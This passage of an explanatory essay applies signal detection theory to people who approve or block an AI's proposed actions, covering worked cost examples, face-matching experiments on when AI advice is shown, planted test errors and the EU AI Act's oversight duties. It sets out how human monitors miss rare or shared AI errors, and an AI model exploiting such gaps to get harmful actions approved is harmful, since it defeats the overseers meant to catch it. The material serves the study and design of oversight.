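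The usage data cannot show whether experienced users are right to delegate more. They may have learned that the agent is reliable on the work they give it, or a long run without a serious error may have made them careless. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the agent, so those who remain would be more trusting as a group even if nobody had changed their mind. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and compare what they approve with what turns out to be harmful. If users are learning, they should delegate more of the tasks the agent rarely fails at and keep checking the others.

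## What the findings imply for people who oversee AI

An overseer is someone who must approve, reject or stop what an AI proposes to do. Examples are a programmer who approves an agent's commands and a senior radiologist who checks an AI's reports. Letting the AI proceed means taking a risk, and blocking it means passing. An overseer can wrongly approve a harmful action or wrongly refuse a good one.

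In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. How often an overseer intervenes is a poor measure of this, because the right rate depends on how often the AI is wrong.

### Oversight as error detection

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to human oversight by treating the AI's errors as the signal. An overseer's sensitivity (d') is how well she tells errors from correct outputs. Since approving is the risky act, a negative response bias (c) means she leans towards approval.

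Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors too, but overseers can detect unfairness only once someone has chosen a standard of fairness. For example, an AI might shortlist the same share of men and women even though a larger share of the women are qualified. That is an error if equally qualified people should have equal chances, but not if the only requirement is equal shares.

Gaube and colleagues describe overseers as gathering cues until they have enough evidence to intervene. Overseers may fail because cues are unavailable, or because they miss or misread them. For example, a radiologist who looks at one brain scan at a time can't see that the AI's accuracy has slowly declined over hundreds of patients. Someone with access to the combined results has to watch for that. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two experiments in which people checked information that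 an AI had extracted. What people saw before and during the task affected how well they detected errors, so sensitivity to errors depends partly on the design of the system.

An overseer who detects an error but can't do anything about it is responsible for harm she can't prevent. Gaube and colleagues, drawing on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024), add that she needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention that is practical in the time available.

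### Why a good overseer intervenes less when the AI improves

In an invented example, approving a harmful action is 50 times as bad as blocking a good one. By the threshold rule, the overseer should block an action when the chance that it is harmful is above 1/51, or about 2%. If 1% of the AI's actions are harmful, she needs evidence that is about twice as likely to appear when an action is harmful as when it is good. If only 0.1% are harmful, the evidence has to be about 20 times as likely.

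Suppose that the evidence of harm follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for good actions and on 1.5 for harmful ones. She should then block any action for which the evidence is above

d'/2 + ln[(1 − q) / (50 × q)] / d',

where q is the share of actions that are harmful.

| | 1% of actions harmful | 0.1% of actions harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Best cutoff | 1.21 | 2.75 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.46 | −2.00 |
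| Share of harmful actions blocked | 62% | 11% |
| Share of good actions blocked | 11% | 0.3% |
| Harmful actions approved, per 1,000 actions | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| Good actions blocked, per 1,000 actions | 113 | 3 |
| Total cost per 1,000 actions | 305 | 48 |
| Total cost if she approved everything | 500 | 50 |

The better AI proposes a tenth as many harmful actions, but the number that get past the overseer falls only to about a quarter, because she now blocks fewer of them. Blocking fewer is still her best policy. If she kept her old cutoff, she would still catch 62% of the harmful actions, but she would also block about 114 good ones in every 1,000. Her total loss would be 133, more than twice the loss from approving everything.

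A low rate of intervention therefore doesn't by itself show that an overseer is complacent. With the better AI, this overseer should approve 99.7% of actions, a higher rate than Claude Code users' approval of the permission requests they see. Her review also saves much less with the better AI, only about 2 per 1,000 actions compared with 195 for the first. If the effort of reading each proposal counts as a loss of even 0.01, she would do better not to read them.

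The calculation assumes that errors become rarer without becoming more serious or easier to spot. If the loss from each harmful action by the better AI were 500 instead of 50, the overseer should go back to catching 62% of them. If danger were easier to recognize (a d' of 3), she should catch about 69% even when only one action in 1,000 is harmful. The paid testers who approved most of the clearly dangerous commands are therefore harder to excuse than users with a high approval rate.

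### Missing what is rare

The overseer in the example misses rare harm because the losses from blocking more actions would be too great. Real people may also miss it because their attention lapses. Gaube and colleagues point out that oversight often involves long periods of passive monitoring, which people are bad at because they can't stay vigilant. Alenezi and colleagues (2015) found that neither enforced rests nor changes of desk maintained people's accuracy in a long face-comparison task. Lapses like these reduce sensitivity (d'), whereas a rational response to a better AI changes only response bias (c).

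Researchers have studied rare targets by asking people whether two photographs show the same person. Border officers make a similar judgment when they compare travelers with their passport photos, and very few travelers are impostors. Papesh and Goldinger found that people were worse at detecting mismatched faces when mismatches were rare, but two other studies found no significant effect on accuracy. Feedback could explain the difference, because Papesh and Goldinger told participants whether each decision was correct, so participants could learn that "match" was nearly always correct.

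*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports a similar comparison in which people also had advice from an AI. The 78 participants judged three sets of 40 pairs of faces, in which 50%, 10% and 5% of the pairs were mismatches. They did not know these percentages. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the sets, but the experiment could easily have missed a loss of accuracy, because the two sets with rare mismatches contained only four and two of them, and each set used different faces. People leaned towards "match" when mismatches were rare. That is sensible if both errors are equally bad, but it would be risky at a border, where letting an impostor through may be far worse than delaying an honest traveler.

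In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), 10% of the face pairs were mismatches and the AI was always right. People who saw only the AI's verdict were more inclined to answer "match" than those who saw a similarity score, and were overconfident about difficult pairs. Favouring "match" can be reasonable when mismatches are rare. Overconfidence is more worrying, because people who are too sure of their answers have little reason to look again.

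### Telling overseers how often the AI errs

Overseers can adjust to an AI's error rate only if they have some idea of it. Carragher and Hancock (2023) gave people one of two face-matching AIs that differed greatly in accuracy. People followed the more accurate one more often, even when nobody had told them how accurate it was.

The first experiment in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* instead varied what people were told about the AI's accuracy. The AI was right about 93% of the time, but the 94 participants read that it was right 95% of the time for one set of faces and 70% for another. For a third set, they read that its accuracy was unknown. The researchers' statistical model gives the following accuracy estimates for a typical person and pair of faces.

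| | Told 95% | Told 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 95% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 73% | 79% |

Neither difference was significant in a direct comparison, but together they show how a warning can backfire. With the lower figure, people making 100 decisions would get about 0.9 fewer correct answers on the 93 pairs that the AI got right, and about 0.5 more on the seven that it got wrong. At these rates, and if all mistakes are equally serious, making people more skeptical helps only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in eight. Vicente and Matute's participants adopted fewer of an AI's errors when warned that it was "20% wrong", an error rate high enough to justify a warning.

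### Showing advice only after a disagreement

An overseer who sees the AI's answer first may never form her own view. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested ways to delay advice from an AI that was right on 92.5% of the pairs of faces. In their last experiment, 86 people judged some pairs with the AI's answer visible from the start. For other pairs, they first decided alone, saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and could then change their answer.

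| Per 1,000 decisions | Advice from the start | Advice after a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted wrong advice | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI and saw no advice | – | 19 |
| All wrong decisions | 77 | 68 |

People accepted wrong advice less than half as often when it came after a contradiction. They were also good at telling which contradictions to take seriously, switching to the AI's answer 59% of the time when it was right and 16% when it was wrong. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, slightly better than the AI's, but the difference from their accuracy when advice was shown at the start was not statistically significant.

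The drawback of delaying advice was that people rejected 41% of the correct advice they saw. Kokje and colleagues warn that delaying advice can make people too reluctant to accept it, which matters most when the AI is much better than the person. In this experiment, though, people rejected correct advice in fewer of their decisions overall, because they had usually reached the right answer before they saw the AI's advice.

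Shared mistakes are a bigger problem for oversight. When the person and the AI made the same mistake, no disagreement prompted the person to look again. On the pairs that the AI got wrong, people were right 62% of the time with delayed advice and 72% of the time with advice from the start. Delaying the advice helped people use a good AI but made them worse at catching its errors, which is an overseer's main task. Kokje and colleagues found that delayed advice did better if they left out the shared mistakes, but that removes people who had already gone wrong from only one side of the comparison. The result also depends on only three wrong verdicts per person in each condition.

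Letting people choose when to see advice did not improve accuracy either. In one experiment, 80 people asked for the AI's verdict on 27% of the pairs and agreed with it more often when they had asked. In another, 77 people always saw the verdict and could ask for a similarity score. They seem to have asked when they doubted the verdict, and the score did not reassure them, so they rejected more correct advice.

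All these participants could judge a pair of faces in a few seconds, but a programmer would have to work out for herself what an agent should do next before she saw its proposal, and she would lose much of the benefit of having one.

### Asking about fewer actions

An automatic check could instead choose which actions an overseer reviews. Suppose it flags 80% of harmful actions and 5% of good ones, and the overseer from the earlier example reviews only those. If 0.1% of all actions are harmful, she sees about 51 in every 1,000, and 1.6% of those are harmful. She should now block 73% of the harmful actions she sees. About 0.4 harmful actions per 1,000 would get through instead of 0.9, and the total cost would fall from 48 to 30, even though she reviews a twentieth as many actions.

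The bettors made good use of advice to pass, which suggests that people can respond well to a flag of this kind. But according to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research suggests that people shift their cutoff toward an aid's verdict by less than they should. An overseer who adjusts too little will approve too many flagged actions. The flags will also help less if the check and the overseer tend to miss the same harmful actions.

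### Measuring both kinds of mistake

When harm is rare, an organization can't easily tell whether its overseers are good at their job. With the better AI and no automatic check, 10,000 actions would include about ten harmful ones. The ideal overseer would block one of them, which her employer could not distinguish from a lucky guess.

One remedy is to plant test errors, which look like harmful proposals but have no effect if the overseer approves them. Airports do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. After 100 test errors, an employer would know to within about ten percentage points what share of them an overseer catches.

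Planting errors as tests also changes where the overseer should set her cutoff. Suppose the tests raise the share of harmful-looking actions from 0.1% to 1%, and her employer treats a missed test as seriously as a missed real error. She should then use the cutoff for 1%. Per 1,000 actions, this would prevent about half a real harmful action, which is worth blocking about 25 good ones, but she would block 111 more good ones. She would catch 62% of the tests, but only 11% of real errors if the tests stopped. A few tests are useful for measurement, but frequent tests make sense only if they restore enough lost attention to outweigh the extra refusals. Tests that are easier to spot than real errors would also make her look better at catching errors than she is.

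Test errors measure wrong approvals, but measuring wrong refusals requires reviewing a random sample of blocked actions, because a blocked action produces no result that could prove the overseer wrong. The two rates together show what needs to change. An overseer who approves many harmful actions and blocks many good ones has low sensitivity, and needs clearer information or better training. One who approves many harmful actions and blocks almost nothing may have set her threshold too far towards approval. Her employer may be the cause, since productivity targets can reward people for accepting an AI's output quickly, as Gaube and colleagues note.

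Averaging different kinds of error can hide a problem. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* reports an experiment in which education experts reviewed student work with a deliberately wrong score, which they believed came from either an AI or a person. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective rating if they thought an AI had given it. When the score was too lenient, its supposed source made no detectable difference. An organization that tested its overseers only with lenient scores would have concluded that they corrected AI and human scores equally well.

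### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, a system must enable its overseers to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also enable them to stay aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

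A stricter rule covers AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. The rule does not apply to systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, which is the task in the face-matching experiments.

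Adding a second overseer stops more harmful actions but also blocks more good ones. If two people with the first cutoff in the example both had to approve every action, and made their errors independently, the harmful actions that got through would fall from 3.8 to 1.5 per 1,000. But the good actions blocked would rise from 113 to 213, so the total loss would fall only from 305 to 287. In practice, the two would probably miss some of the same errors. Each might also leave the checking to the other, a risk that Gaube and colleagues identified when they applied their framework to hiring.

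These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

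Critics doubt that people can do what Article 14 of the AI Act expects of them. A 2025 post on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, argues that the Act presumes almost superhuman abilities and that oversight could become an empty formality. *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the Act puts the duty to enable awareness of the bias on providers, and so does not adequately address design and context as causes. The experiments support this second objection. An overseer may know about automation bias and still be unable to tell which outputs are wrong, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.
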